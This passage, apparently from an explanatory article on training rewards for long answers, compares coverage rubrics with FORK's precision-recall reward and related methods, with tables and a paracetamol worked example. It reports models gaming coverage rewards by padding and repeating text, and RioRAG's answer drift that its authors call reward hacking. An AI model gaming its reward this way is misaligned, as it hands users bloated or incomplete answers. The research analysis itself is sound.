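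The damage also depended on the subject. For creative and other writing, two judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the coverage-trained model. In science, one of these judges preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and the other in about 90%. Win rates from a single judge, including those below, therefore need some caution.

### FORK, step by step

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, keep the coverage reward and add a measure of precision. Their reward, FORK, first splits an answer into units of about one sentence each, leaving out greetings and headings. A grader then finds the units that serve each criterion the answer meets. Every such criterion has one point of credit, which its units share equally:

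credit of a unit = sum of 1 / (number of units serving the criterion), over all criteria the unit serves

A liver warning that appears once gets a full point, but if it appears four times, each copy gets a quarter of a point. The grader chooses a threshold for the answer, and units with at least that much credit count as necessary. The grader is also instructed to reject units that only repeat an earlier one, so with a threshold of 0.25 it could keep the first liver warning and drop the other three.

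The grader separately judges whether each unit is factually correct, relying on its own knowledge rather than a search. Precision is then

P = (units that are both necessary and correct) / (all units)

This is stricter than factual precision, because a true sentence that nobody needed lowers the score as much as a false one. Recall, R, is the ordinary rubric coverage, and the reward combines the two:

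F-beta = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

When β is 1, this is the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall. A higher β gives more weight to recall.

Suppose each of the eight claims in the long paracetamol answer is a unit. Only the two warnings are necessary and correct, so P is 2/8, R is 0.5 and the score is 0.33. Replacing the wrong dose with the right one raises P to 3/8, R to 1 and the score to 0.55. Adding the right dose without removing the wrong one gives a score of 0.50. The coverage reward is the same for both repairs, but FORK gives a higher score to the one that removes the error.

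The preference is small because the wrong dose is one unit among nine. R weights its criteria differently, but P counts every unit equally, so FORK doesn't penalize a dangerous error more than a harmless one.

### What the added precision changed

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical questions and had GPT-5.4 evaluate the answers. The table compares several rewards. Its win rates are against the untrained model and come from a judge that didn't see the rubric.

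| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length (characters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage with two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Multiplying length by precision gives a rough estimate of how much useful text an answer contains. Coverage training added about 6,800 characters, and about 18% of them were necessary and correct. FORK added about 1,100 characters, and about 68% of them were necessary and correct. The coverage-trained answers contained more useful text in total, but a reader had to find it among far more text that was unnecessary or incorrect.

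Many of these answers probably ended only because they hit the 2,000-token limit. In one example, the coverage-trained model answered a question about an allergic cough, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", then began answering the question again.

The two general criteria in the third row were that everything in an answer be necessary and that the answer be factually correct, but they hardly helped. As two items in a long weighted sum, they were presumably worth less than the points a model could gain by writing more. In FORK's harmonic mean, by contrast, low precision pulls down the whole score.

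(The paper's abstract compares FORK's 68.0% with 10.6%, the win rate of a method that adds new criteria during training. The standard coverage reward's figure is the 3.1% in the table.)

Compared with the untrained model, FORK improved completeness from 4.83 to 5.73 and safety from 5.46 to 6.06 on the same 7-point scale. Factual correctness was almost unchanged (4.90 before, 4.81 after), and conciseness fell from 5.58 to 4.49. FORK thus prevented most of the harm from coverage training, but it didn't make the model more accurate.

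The simplest alternative, a reward based on the grader's overall preference, had nearly the same win rate. It had an advantage in this test because, like the win rate, it was based on comparisons with the untrained model's answers. FORK's clearest benefit over it is five more points of recall.

The win rates also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues tried a simpler version of FORK that asks the grader directly whether each unit is necessary. With the main instructions, its win rate was 44.0% and FORK's was 68.0%. With another set, the rates were 84.6% and 84.8%, so the advantage of sharing credit among units disappeared. The researchers didn't test the coverage-only rewards with the second set because they had done so badly with the first, so it isn't known how much better a different judge would have rated them.

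Coverage training did less harm on science questions. Answers grew from about 2,700 characters to 4,500, and the win rate was 38.6%. FORK with β at 1.25 raised the win rate to 61.5% but lowered recall by one point.

### Why the harmonic mean kept more recall

Ryu and colleagues also trained models with the simple average of precision and recall, and with other values of β. The last column shows how many points of precision would raise the score as much as one point of recall, starting from the untrained model's P and R.

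| Combination | Recall | Precision | One point of recall is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2 | 55.3 | 1 |
| F-beta, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 4.3 |
| F-beta, β = 1.25 | 35.8 | 49.0 | 6.6 |
| F-beta, β = 2 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 17 |

For a simple average, a point of precision is as good as a point of recall, so a model can raise its score by whichever is easier. Deleting an unneeded sentence is usually easier than covering another criterion. For F-beta, the exchange rate comes from comparing how fast the score changes with R and with P:

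value of recall relative to precision = β² × (P/R)²

The untrained model's precision was about twice its recall. The harmonic mean is more sensitive to the lower of the two values, so even with β at 1, a small gain in recall raised the score more than four times as much as an equal gain in precision.

With β at 1.25, recall matched the coverage reward's 35.7, and precision was still almost twice as high as under that reward. Raising β to 2 lowered precision by another five points and did not increase recall. Recall had stopped at about the same level in coverage training, so there was probably little more to gain.

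The harmonic mean may not be the right choice everywhere. KLCF, Li and colleagues' method for rewarding facts the model has already learned, adds its terms and still raised both precision and recall. FORK's recall started far behind its precision, and a simple average protects recall least in that situation.

### Other combined rewards

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information in answers based on supplied documents. They trained a reward model for each kind of problem and used a weighted sum of the three rewards to train T5-large, a small model by today's standards.

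Changing the weight on the relevance reward alone controlled answer length. Compared with a weight of 0.4, answers were 32% longer at 0.3 and 46% longer at 0.2. In a separate test without the relevance reward, answers were 76% longer than with all three rewards because the model copied large parts of the documents, and the completeness reward rose sharply.

Longer answers scored better on factual correctness in the first of these tests, whereas answers written from memory usually become less precise as they get longer. The model could copy the extra material from the documents, so it didn't have to rely on facts it only partly remembered.

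Precision and recall are easier to define when one source contains everything relevant. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o first extracted claims from each conversation. Recall was the share of those claims that followed from the note. Precision was the share of the note's claims that followed from the conversation, and the reward was ten times the F1 of the two.

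| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| After training | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |

Precision and coverage both improved, and F1 also rose from 0.753 to 0.788 on conversations from another source. The same scoring tool supplied the reward and these results, so the separate comparison by GPT-5 is useful. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity but rated the two sets of notes about equal for factuality. The abstract also mentions a preference for factuality, but the detailed results don't show a clear one. The reward gives every claim in the conversation equal weight, so a model can't learn from it which claims a doctor would leave out.

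RioRAG, from Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combines coverage with a length penalty instead of precision. It retrieves web pages for a question, extracts short facts from each page and merges them into a checklist. The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers, multiplied by a factor that shrinks once the answer exceeds a set length:

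e^(−k × ((length − free length)/τ)^m)

Here k, τ and m control how quickly the penalty grows. Like TREC's old character allowance, this rewards only brevity.

On LongFact, RioRAG covered 72.8% of the expected facts, compared with 49.6% for a model that received the retrieved pages without this training. Removing the length penalty lowered coverage to 56.2%, so the penalty somehow improved recall as well as brevity. Without the penalty, answers grew during training while the reward stayed almost flat. The researchers call this reward hacking, but with so little gain in reward, it looks more like drift that nothing in the reward discouraged.

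Measured hallucination also fell on another benchmark, from 37.0% with the retrieved pages alone to 20.9%, even though the reward has no term for false claims. The checklist came from pages the model could read, so covering more of it may have kept the answers closer to their sources.

### Necessary according to whom?

FORK's precision depends on judging which units are necessary, and language models aren't very good at this. Ryu and colleagues compared their training grader with the majority verdict of three leading models on 40 answers. The correlation was 0.70 for factual correctness but only 0.53 for necessity when the grader judged it directly. They introduced shared credit for this reason.

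To test it, they removed units from 40 answers, starting with those their method labelled unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the units were gone. The method had labelled 51% unnecessary, so some of the last of these to be removed were evidently useful. When the grader judged necessity directly, coverage fell steadily from the start, so sharing credit identifies removable text more accurately.

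But this test uses the rubric to determine what counts as a loss. A unit that serves no criterion gets no credit, and under the instructions it is never necessary. If the rubric omits a warning about alcohol, including that warning in the answer doesn't change the coverage reward, but FORK lowers the score for it.

In the paracetamol example, the answer scores 0.55 with the dose corrected. If the model then deletes everything except the dose and the two warnings, the answer scores a perfect 1. The user had asked what paracetamol is and how much an adult can take, but the shortened answer no longer says what the drug is for.

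Tests on rubrics from other sources give some idea of how much this matters. On HealthBench, the untrained model covered 13.4% of the criteria, the coverage-trained model 25.9% and the FORK-trained model 25.2%, so penalizing unlisted content lowered coverage by only 0.7 percentage points. The gap was larger on ResearchQA, a set of questions about scientific research, where coverage was 64.4% after coverage training and 58.9% after FORK training, compared with 48.3% for the untrained model. FORK may have taught the model to omit content that the training rubrics treated as unnecessary but ResearchQA's rubrics required. Hiding a random fifth of each rubric during training, then measuring coverage of the hidden criteria, would test this explanation.
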